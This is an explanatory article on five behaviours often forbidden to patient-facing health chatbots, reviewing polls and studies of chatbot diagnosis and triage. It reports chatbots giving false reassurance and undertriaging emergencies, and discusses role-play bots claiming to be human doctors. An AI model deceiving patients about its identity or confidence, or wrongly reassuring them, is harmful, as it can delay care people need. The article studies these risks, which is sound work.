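# Forbidden behaviours for healthcare chatbots: diagnosing, prescribing, hiding uncertainty, claiming to be human, and showing patients clinician-only conclusions

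## What patient-facing health chatbots do and which five behaviours are forbidden

A health chatbot is software that answers questions about symptoms, test results and treatments in ordinary conversation. It is patient-facing if its messages go to patients, not only to doctors or nurses. Developers often forbid five behaviours in patient-facing chatbots: diagnosing, prescribing, hiding uncertainty, claiming to be human, and showing patients conclusions meant for clinicians.

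Most current health chatbots run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next word or part of a word. That text includes a great deal of medicine, so even a model not designed for medical use can produce a fluent diagnosis when someone describes a symptom. The mechanism doesn't separate explaining an illness from diagnosing one, so developers have to add that separation themselves.

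The simplest place to add it is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any patient writes to it. A clinic's system prompt may run to pages. At the other extreme, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four general-purpose models a single line, "You are a helpful assistant", followed by 227 real questions from patients on online consultation sites. Even so, 97% of the replies indicated that the person should consult a professional. Some caution evidently comes from the model's training and needs no instruction. (The replies date from July 2025, and one that ends by recommending a doctor may well have begun by naming a disease.)

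### How many people ask chatbots about health

About a third of American adults (34%) use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which is based on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

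Other polls found similar figures. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked in February and March about use over the past year and found 32%. A KFF (2026) poll published in June found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. West Health (2026), working with Gallup, put the figure at one in four adults, or over 66 million people, based on interviews in the last three months of 2025. The pollsters asked different questions, so only KFF's two-year comparison gives much evidence of growth.

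OpenAI's counts are far larger because they cover the world. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reported more than 300 million. These totals presumably include questions about workouts as well as chest pain. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a panel of Americans shared a year of ChatGPT conversations, 3.4 million in total. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and 49% of participants had at least one conversation that touched on it. Participants opted in, so they may not be representative of ChatGPT's users as a whole.

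Many users have no clinician to catch a chatbot's mistake later, and this matters more for the prohibitions than the total number of users. In KFF's spring poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports that 15% of British adults have used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another part of the National Health Service. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 21% had decided against seeking professional care at least once because of something a chatbot said. Some of them were surely right, since plenty of complaints clear up without help, but the survey doesn't show which of them needed a doctor.

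The same polls also give a reason not to apply the rules too broadly. Among KFF's AI health users, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A chatbot that only tells these people to ask their doctor gives them very little help.

### Four kinds of deployment

*General consumer assistants* such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions on any subject, including health. Rock Health found that 23% of respondents used ChatGPT for health information in late 2025 and 15% used Gemini, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Companies have since added health features that draw on a person's medical records and fitness data. In January OpenAI described its feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its July announcement omitted that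 sentence and made the weaker statement that ChatGPT does not replace the care and judgment of medical professionals. Clinicians do not routinely read these conversations.

*Symptom checkers* ask about a person's age, sex and symptoms, then return a list of possible conditions and a triage recommendation, which is advice on how urgently the person needs care and where to get it. Many are older than language models and run on hand-written rules or tables of probabilities. Of the four kinds of chatbot, they come closest to openly diagnosing, usually under a heading like "possible causes".

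*Intake and messaging assistants* belong to a clinic or hospital. An intake assistant interviews the patient before a clinician gets involved; a messaging assistant drafts or sends replies to patients' questions. The best-documented research example is g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history and writes up the case for a doctor. Google researchers tested it with patient actors. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built it around clinician sign-off, in which a licensed professional reads a conclusion, edits it if necessary and approves it before the patient receives it. The prohibition on showing patients clinician-only conclusions applies mainly to intake and messaging assistants, because consumer assistants have no clinician to send conclusions to.

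*Companion and role-play bots* speak in the voice of a character. If the character is a doctor or a therapist, the system prompt may instruct the model to stay in that role, which conflicts with the rule against claiming to be human. People also use general assistants this way, so a product's label is a poor guide to what its users take it for. In the KFF poll, 9% of adults had talked through personal mental health concerns with an AI as they would with a companion. In the Rutgers study, emotional support was the largest category of health conversation on ChatGPT, at 20%.

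### The five prohibitions

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that it has burned when she urinates for the past two days and that her back has started to ache. Each sentence in the right-hand column would break one of the rules.

| Prohibition | What it rules out | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not diagnose | Naming the condition this patient has | "You have a bladder infection." |
| Do not prescribe | Choosing a drug or dose for this patient, or changing one | "Take nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for five days." |
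| Do not hide uncertainty | Presenting a guess as a fact, or leaving out a doubt that would change what the patient does | "Your kidneys are fine, so there's no need to get this checked." |
| Do not claim to be human | Stating or implying that a person, or a licensed professional, is writing | "I'm a nurse on the night team and I see this every week." |
| Do not show clinician-only conclusions | Passing on an assessment written for a clinician before the clinician has approved it | "My note to your doctor puts kidney infection first and kidney stones second." |

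The rows overlap. The reassurance about her kidneys is also a diagnosis of sorts, because it excludes a disease. The leaked note contains a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain her symptoms. An intake assistant is allowed to write that list but not to send it to her, so the leak breaks a different rule from the one in the top row.

No single law or standard contains all five prohibitions, so the list is assembled from several sources. Licensing law reserves diagnosis and treatment for qualified people. Device rules cover software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat, which is one reason a company might describe its product's intended use carefully. Disclosure laws in some places require a bot to identify itself as one. Some American states have gone further on mental health and banned apps from offering therapeutic decision-making, according to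 Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

The other two prohibitions come more from developers. Keeping a draft assessment from the patient is a design decision, like the one Vedadi and colleagues made. Candour about uncertainty depends largely on how companies train and test their models, and OpenAI lists explaining uncertainty among the skills it has improved in its recent models. Reis and colleagues say language models in healthcare operate in a regulatory grey area. The King's College London researchers note that the United Kingdom has no single regulatory framework for AI in healthcare, though a national commission is now considering how the rules should change. A chatbot can therefore break one of the five prohibitions and still be lawful where it operates, and a developer can drop a prohibition that no law imposes.

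### Individualised medical advice

The rules against diagnosing and prescribing require a line between advice and information, and Vedadi and colleagues draw an unusually explicit one. They count both diagnoses and management recommendations as individualised medical advice. A diagnosis tells the patient that they have a specific condition, based on an interpretation of their own symptoms, history or test results. A management recommendation suggests a course of action, such as a treatment plan, medication, lifestyle change, test or referral, fitted to the patient's needs and goals.

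That leaves general health information, which is true whoever reads it. An example is "Burning on passing urine is a common sign of a bladder infection, and back pain with fever can mean that an infection has reached the kidneys." A rough test is whether the sentence could go into a printed leaflet unchanged. "You have a bladder infection" fails this test because it is true of only some readers.

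The management half of this definition is broad. An image in OpenAI's July announcement shows ChatGPT reviewing a user's recent activity, spotting a skipped workout and suggesting a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner. g-AMIE would have had to withhold that suggestion because it is a lifestyle change tailored to one person. Google's researchers wanted a wide safety margin around an interview that a doctor would complete, whereas OpenAI sells an assistant whose appeal lies in personal suggestions, so the two developers are not really disagreeing about medicine here.

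Read literally, the definition also forbids emergency referrals that any sensible designer would allow. For example, it forbids "With that fever and back pain, go to an emergency department tonight" because the referral is fitted to an individual. Anyone who adopts the definition has to write an exception for emergencies and decide what counts as one.

Users often ask chatbots about someone else's health. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week in October about healthcare for another person. A diagnosis of a user's child or elderly father is still individualised advice, and the chatbot bases it on a second-hand account.

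### Rules about authority and rules about honesty

The prohibitions on diagnosing, prescribing and showing clinician-only conclusions all concern authority. A chatbot that tells a patient "You have a bladder infection" may be as correct as a doctor who says the same, but it lacks the authority to say it. Someone with that authority can supply it. In Vedadi and colleagues' design, a physician reviews the draft diagnosis and plan and authorises their release, and the patient can then legitimately receive the conclusions that the software had to withhold during the interview. A legislature or regulator can go further and let software act without a clinician reading every case. Guidance on a World Health Organization portal is also conditional. Pujari (2026), in *External facing*, lists chatbots that assist in telemedicine as allowed and AI that replaces doctors "without proper oversight" as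 not allowed. That distinction depends largely on what counts as proper oversight.

Hiding uncertainty and claiming to be human are both dishonest. The harm starts when the patient believes something false, and no licence can make that belief true. A hospital could authorise a chatbot to renew a prescription, but it can't make the chatbot a human nurse. Even a licensed doctor does wrong by hiding a serious doubt from a patient.

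Progress in AI therefore affects the two groups differently. If software comes to diagnose as well as doctors do, the argument for restricting diagnosis to doctors gets weaker, and a regulator might reasonably relax that rule. The honesty rules would still apply in full and would probably matter more, because a patient who acts on a chatbot's diagnosis without consulting a doctor has only the chatbot's stated confidence to judge it by.

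The two groups of rules can conflict within a single reply. Suppose a patient asks an intake assistant, halfway through the interview, what it thinks is wrong. A system like g-AMIE already has a provisional differential diagnosis by then, because it uses one to choose its questions. Replying "I have no idea" would protect the doctor's authority, but it would be false. The assistant can follow both kinds of rule by saying "I can't give you a diagnosis, but a doctor will review this and write to you."

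A doctor's sign-off authorises the advice in a message written by software, but it also leaves open a question of honesty, because the patient may still want to know who or what wrote the message. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of American adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about any use of AI in their care. In the King's College London survey, between 58% and 63% of respondents, depending on the use, wanted advance notice and the chance to opt out.

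A chatbot that plays a doctor at a person's request does not break the rule against claiming to be human, because the person knows that the doctor is a character. But they may lose sight of this over weeks of conversation, and someone who finds a ready-made "doctor" written by a stranger may never have known it. If either person sincerely asks whether they are talking to a real doctor, the chatbot must not say yes, even if they had asked for the role-play.

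## Diagnosing: where health information ends and a diagnosis begins

To diagnose someone is to tell them which condition they have, or which they don't. Philosophers of language would call this a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, like a verdict. The same words can be a diagnosis in one conversation and not in another. "Burning urination with back pain and fever is typical of a kidney infection" is general information in a leaflet, but it is a diagnosis when a chatbot says it to a woman who has reported those symptoms and asked what is wrong with her.

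The leaflet test misses some diagnoses because it covers only the sentence, not the patient's question. A better definition is that a chatbot diagnoses when a reasonable patient would take its reply as a claim about what is or isn't causing their own complaint.

Several related activities are not diagnosis under this definition. Explaining how kidney infections develop makes no claim about the reader. Neither does listing the common causes of a symptom, as long as everyone with that symptom would get the same list. Triage does not have to involve a diagnosis either. A nurse can send a man with crushing chest pain to hospital without deciding whether the cause is his heart. Urging someone to see a doctor implies even less, only that a professional should take a look.

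### Hard cases

A chatbot that says "these symptoms fit several conditions, including a kidney infection" may be giving information or a diagnosis, depending on how it produced the list. If it gives the same list to anyone who mentions burning when urinating, the list is information. If it first asks about fever, discharge and past kidney stones, then drops or reorders conditions based on the answers, the list is a differential diagnosis for that patient. The word "including" makes the claim more tentative, but it is still a claim about that patient.

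The reply "This is probably not serious" names no disease, so a filter that searches for disease names would let it through. It is still a diagnosis, like the earlier reassurance about her kidneys, but a much broader one, because it implies that she probably has none of the dangerous conditions that start this way. A chatbot also needs more evidence to reassure her than to send her to hospital, because it has to exclude all of those conditions before reassuring her, while a single one it can't exclude is enough reason to send her.

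The same reasoning applies to triage when the advice is to wait. Telling a patient to see a doctor in the next few weeks implies that nothing dangerous will happen before then, whereas telling them to go tonight implies only that something dangerous might happen.

A chatbot can explain a patient's lab result without diagnosing, as long as it doesn't say what caused the result or whether it is harmless. In *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, Weinstock (2026) describes turning to ChatGPT about her blood results at a weekend, when her doctor was offline. Her ferritin, a protein that stores iron, was 203.73 micrograms per litre, and anything over 150 counted as raised. A chatbot can explain what ferritin is, say that her level is above the range, and add that inflammation, liver disease and iron overload can all raise it. Telling her "Yours is up because you had a cold" or "that's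 only slightly high, don't worry" would be a diagnosis. Weinstock wanted to know whether to worry. A chatbot that keeps strictly to the rule can't tell her that she is fine, but it can tell her how soon to ring the doctor.

A chatbot can diagnose a patient through its advice, without naming a condition. Suppose a man reports tightness in his chest after dinner, and the chatbot suggests an antacid and a good night's sleep. The reply doesn't mention heartburn, but the advice is safe only if he has heartburn. A reviewer can catch replies like this by asking whether the advice is safe only if the patient has, or lacks, a particular condition. If so, the chatbot has made a diagnosis.

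### How a wrong diagnosis causes harm

A chatbot that diagnoses is most dangerous when it gives false reassurance. It tells someone in the early stages of a serious illness that their condition is minor, so they wait and get treatment later than they would have without the chatbot. The delay matters most in conditions that worsen within hours.

False alarms do less damage per person but affect far more people. They lead to worry, unnecessary tests and crowded emergency departments. Search engines caused this problem long before chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can intensify health anxiety by putting severe or unlikely conditions first.

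Anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first explanation offered, can make either error last. A patient who believes she has a bladder infection may tell her doctor about her bladder symptoms and leave out her back pain. The doctor may then start from her theory and look for evidence that fits it.

Researchers have much better evidence that chatbots give wrong answers than that those answers injure patients. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* discusses an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete descriptions like those people type when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert evaluators both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The experiment didn't measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late, nor do most studies in this area.

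### The arithmetic of uncommon diseases

Even a fairly accurate chatbot is usually wrong when it announces an uncommon disease. Suppose 2% of the people who describe a certain symptom have a serious condition. Suppose also that the chatbot has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of those who have the condition) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of those who don't). For 1,000 users:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
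|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says yes | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Chatbot says no | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 people told they have the condition, 18 (about 16%) have it. False alarms outnumber correct diagnoses because they come from a much larger group. A tenth of the 980 people without the condition is 98, while nine-tenths of the 20 people with it is 18. The chatbot also wrongly reassures 2 in every 1,000 users.

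The result depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people asking. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, the same chatbot would be right about 69% of the time when it said a patient had it. Testing a diagnostic model on hospital cases can therefore make it look far more reliable than it would be with the general public. The result also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If sensitivity and specificity both rose to 99%, a positive in the original group would be right about 67% of the time, and wrongful reassurance would fall to 2 in 10,000.

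A chatbot that told each of these 116 people "You have this condition" would be wrong five times out of six. It could accurately tell all of them "This is one possibility, and a test could settle it", which would be useful because their risk has risen from 2% to 16%. Doctors face the same base rates, but they examine the patient or order a test before committing to a diagnosis, while a chatbot usually has only the conversation.

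### What happened when the public used capable models

The arithmetic assumes that the user tells the chatbot what it needs to know and understands the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do both. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

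The researchers then recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the medical conditions that informed the choice, until each group had produced 600 responses.

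The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when given the scenarios directly. For people using the same models, those rates were less than 34.5% and less than 44.2%, respectively. The control group chose the right course of action just as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

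Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out details the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations. On average they suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, a figure that would have been much higher if users had been good at picking the right suggestion. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

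This is good evidence that a model's exam score doesn't predict how well its users will do. It is weaker evidence that chatbots make people worse off, because participants who used them chose appropriate care about as often as the control group, and choosing appropriate care matters more to a patient than naming the disease. The participants were also acting out a written case, so they couldn't notice symptoms the doctors hadn't included. The models are also old, since the team collected its data between August and October 2024.

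### The ChatGPT Health triage study and its critics

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing ChatGPT Health two days after OpenAI launched it on 7 January 2026. It then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms and history only and another that added test results or examination findings. They ran each version 16 times, producing 960 responses, and varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had played down or exaggerated the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

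The main result was that the chatbot undertriaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%), recommending less urgent care than the doctors had. It also overtriaged 83 of 128 non-urgent responses (65%), though it sent none of those to an emergency department. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, and it never undertriaged in a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

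ChatGPT Health's explanations show how false reassurance arises. In an asthma case, its explanation mentioned the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The other emergency was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When given only symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent this patient to the emergency department every time. When lab results were added, it failed to do so in 5 of 16 responses, and one explanation described the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms, but in none when it added normal blood tests, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

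The test also looked at anchoring in the software. In borderline cases, a remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. But only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed such a remark stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

The 52% figure now looks unreliable as a general estimate, because it rests on four vignettes about two diseases, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested those vignettes on six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original prompt, the models undertriaged 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers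 rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when they kept the patient's words but required a single-letter answer.

The graders scored all of the free-text "errors" as "within 24–48 hours", but the replies on the symptom-only cases told the patient to be seen that same day, and often to go to the emergency department if, say, a ketone reading was high. A doctor who checked two of these replies judged them safe and thought the lower urgency level was right. One doctor's review of two replies doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that part of the original failure rate came from a disagreement about the answer key. The critics did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and symptom-only asthma remained a problem in every format they tried.

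About 60% of the free-text answers in their work also made escalation depend on something the patient could check, which is a useful way to give advice without diagnosing. For example, "Go in if your ketones are high" gives the patient a rule for seeking care without concluding that she has ketoacidosis. This advice works only if she owns a meter and uses it.

A more recent test did not force the chatbots to answer with a letter. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three consumer chatbots in July. Respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which model had written them. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and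 Grok 4.1 22%. The team deliberately made a third of its questions emergencies, so ordinary users would see different error rates. A much smaller comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, included five emergencies. ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five to hospital, while the NHS 111 online symptom checker referred one of them, a sudden rise in eye pressure, to a nurse's call. Both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection.

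These studies used different questions and scoring rules, so their results can't be plotted as a single trend. Still, the newer models' rates of wrongful reassurance in emergencies are mostly well below 52%, and models have improved again since July. The problem is probably getting rarer, but no test has shown that it has stopped.

### The argument for the ban

The case for forbidding diagnosis has six premises:

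1. People act on a diagnosis, and sometimes the action is staying at home.
2. A chatbot diagnoses from a typed account, which is often incomplete, and it can't examine anyone.
3. Some of its diagnoses will therefore be wrong, and with millions of users some of the errors will be dangerous.
4. Patients usually can't tell which diagnoses are wrong.
5. No clinician is reading the conversation who could.
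6. A chatbot that explains, triages and refers, but doesn't diagnose, keeps most of the benefit.

There is decent evidence that people act on what they read. In the King's College London survey, for example, some people decided against seeking care. Incomplete accounts are also well documented, including in Bean and colleagues' transcripts, and any method of diagnosis, human or otherwise, would probably make some dangerous errors across millions of cases.

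The claim that patients can't spot errors also looks sound. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's voice affects self-diagnosis, explains that lay users aren't trained to weigh one possible condition against another, so they have few independent grounds for checking a recommendation. A confident tone makes checking even harder. Bean and colleagues' results support the claim, since their participants' final lists were barely more accurate than the suggestions they had chosen from. However, some users steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes, and one held back a symptom to test its answer.

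The last two premises are much less certain. A clinic can design the system so that a clinician reads the conversation. Whether a chatbot that doesn't diagnose keeps most of the benefit depends on whether the patient has anyone else to ask.

### The objection that models now match doctors

The strongest objection to the ban is that if software diagnoses as accurately as a doctor, forbidding it to diagnose doesn't reduce the errors patients face. This objection has become much harder to dismiss. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) accepts that AI excels at diagnosis, but holds that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. Doctors also make diagnostic errors, in 10–15% of clinical encounters by one estimate.

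That estimate appears in the largest test with real users, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). *SymptomAI* studied 13,917 Fitbit users who described their symptoms to an experimental Google chatbot and saw a list of possible causes. Later, 1,228 of them reported what a health professional had diagnosed. For 517 of these cases, doctors read the transcript and wrote their own lists, and other doctors compared the lists without knowing who had written them. The chatbot's top five included the reported diagnosis significantly more often than the doctors' did (odds ratio 2.56).

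The study also tested a remedy for incomplete accounts by randomly assigning users to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead, much as consumer chatbots do, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before giving the final list. Accuracy averaged about 28% higher in those four, and it made little difference whether the questions came from a medical textbook or the model chose its own. So some of the failure that Bean and colleagues observed probably comes from how consumer chatbots run a conversation, which developers can fix without a more capable model.

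The comparison with doctors is less fair than it looks. The doctors were reading someone else's interview and couldn't ask questions or see the patient. The study treated whatever diagnosis the user reported as correct, and only people who had seen a professional had one to report. Including the right disease in a list of five is also easier than naming it outright. Most importantly, the study measured accuracy, not what people did after reading the list, where Bean and colleagues found many of the problems. Google's disclaimer describes SymptomAI as a research prototype "not for diagnostic use", but the chatbot showed thousands of people lists of diagnoses based on their symptoms.

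### The Boston clinic study

The best evidence on what happens when a chatbot names possible diagnoses to real patients comes from *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). The study tested AMIE, the Google system behind g-AMIE, in a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Unlike g-AMIE, the Boston version showed patients its possible diagnoses without waiting for a clinician's approval.

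One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised it so that the patient could correct any errors, and then presented possible diagnoses tentatively, with disclaimers, as things to discuss with the doctor. If the patient asked, it also offered possible next steps. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor or nurse practitioner due to see the patient. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, which the researchers kept for evaluation and did not show to the patient or the clinician.

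A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt on any of four grounds:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant emotional distress caused by the interaction;
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

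The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but they did make remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked questions to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's belief that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives a higher count, with supervisors correcting or adding to as many as six chats. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that *The Lancet* has since published the study.

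Two of the 100 patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis. Eight weeks after the visit, a panel of doctors established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions had included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The match was among the top three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%). These figures support the tentative framing, because AMIE would have been wrong for 43 of the 98 patients if it had announced its leading candidate as the diagnosis.

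Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of the patient's records, AMIE's transcript and, for in-person visits, a physical examination.

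That last advantage makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement, often that of a clinician who had been sent AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, though not significantly. The cases may have been easier, or some clinicians may have anchored on the list, a risk the supervisors warned about. Clinicians who had read the material reported in 57% of survey responses that it had definitely or probably changed what they did at the visit.

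The clinic also excluded many of the patients for whom a wrong diagnosis would be most dangerous. Its staff had already filtered out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. It also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, those whose primary language wasn't English, and those who had only a phone to chat on. Two people still turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that wasn't in their booking, and a public chatbot would encounter such people often.

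The study had no control group, so nobody knows whether patients who used AMIE fared better or worse than they would have otherwise. The sample was also small. If 3% of such chats warranted a stop, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Google's parent company paid for the study, and the team switched to a smaller, faster model halfway through because of delays.

Within those limits, the result is encouraging. It shows that a chatbot can give screened patients a tentative list of diagnoses without obvious trouble when a doctor is watching and the patient has another appointment within days. Those two safeguards mean that a clinician is there to catch a mistake, which isn't true for someone using a consumer chatbot alone.

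### What the ban costs people without a doctor

If a chatbot refuses to diagnose and says "ask your doctor," a patient with an appointment on Thursday will be uncertain for a few more days. Someone who can't get or afford an appointment, like some of the AI users in KFF's poll, may not get a diagnosis at all.

There is some evidence that symptom-assessment software helps people use care more sensibly. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues followed people's intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom-assessment platform. Users became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. A ban on every personalised list of possible causes would make such products much less useful.

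In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the chatbot correctly reassured 882 people and wrongly reassured 2. Forbidding it to reassure anyone might save the 2, if they then sought care, but would leave the 882 worrying or looking for an appointment they didn't need. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the condition is, how quickly it worsens, and how hard it is to see a doctor. It is clearly justified for a possible heart attack but probably not for a rash.

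Doctors avoid much of this dilemma through safety-netting, which means telling patients which changes should bring them back. A chatbot can do this without diagnosing anyone. It could tell the woman, "Most people with burning like this have something easily treated. Fever, vomiting or pain in your side would mean getting seen today." This gives her much of the comfort of a diagnosis and a way to find out if the reassurance doesn't apply to her. She may still need to see someone who can prescribe an antibiotic.

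Some patient advocates seem to draw the line somewhere other than diagnosis. DHInsights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes a draft users' guide from a group of advocates, clinicians, technologists and ethicists. Its provisional "red lines" for patients, which do not include asking what might be wrong, are using a chatbot in an emergency, using one to calculate medication doses, and entering information that identifies them.

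The case for a strict ban is stronger in mental health. In *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, Paulus, Torous and colleagues (2026) conclude that general-purpose models are "not convincingly safe" as stand-alone tools for self-diagnosis or treatment guidance. They also report that models often miss indirect signs of risk, such as hopelessness. No blood test can later confirm or rule out a psychiatric diagnosis, and the Boston study excluded these patients, so its findings are no reassurance here.

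For physical complaints, the evidence supports a narrower rule than a ban on discussing possible causes. A chatbot that interviews the patient first could reasonably list a few possible causes, explain which test or change in symptoms would distinguish them, and send the patient for care whenever it can't rule out something dangerous. It should not present a single disease as fact, and it should be most reluctant to tell someone, without conditions, that nothing is wrong.

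## Prescribing: from dose advice to automated renewals

A prescription authorises a pharmacist to supply a drug to a named person. Most chatbots cannot issue one, but the rule against prescribing also covers advice, because people can follow it with drugs they already have at home or can buy online. A developer applying the rule has to distinguish five acts, which require very different knowledge of the patient. The examples below return to the woman with burning urination and an aching back.

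| Act | Example | What the chatbot must know about her |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a drug does | "Nitrofurantoin is an antibiotic used for bladder infections." | Nothing |
| Suggesting a drug or a substitute | "Nitrofurantoin would suit you." | Her diagnosis, allergies and other medicines, and whether she is pregnant |
| Stating a dose for this person | "Take 100 mg twice a day." | All of that, plus how well her kidneys work |
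| Renewing an existing prescription | Sending her pharmacy another 90 days of her blood pressure tablets | Whether the drug still works, and whether anything has changed since a clinician chose it |
| Starting a new prescription | Sending her pharmacy a first course of nitrofurantoin | Everything a prescriber would need to choose the drug and the dose |

Explaining a drug is general health information. Suggesting a drug or stating a dose is individualised medical advice, even though neither authorises a pharmacy to dispense a drug. Starting or renewing a prescription does authorise dispensing, so licensing law reserves both for qualified people.

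Choosing a drug nearly always involves a diagnosis. Nitrofurantoin at 100 mg twice a day is a standard treatment for a bladder infection, but it reaches only low levels in kidney tissue. If the woman's backache means that the infection has spread to her kidneys, she needs a different drug, even though the chatbot gave the correct dose for a bladder infection. A renewal is easier because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose. The remaining task is to check that the prescription is still appropriate, which can be trivial or quite hard depending on the drug.

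### Missed pills and stopping a medicine

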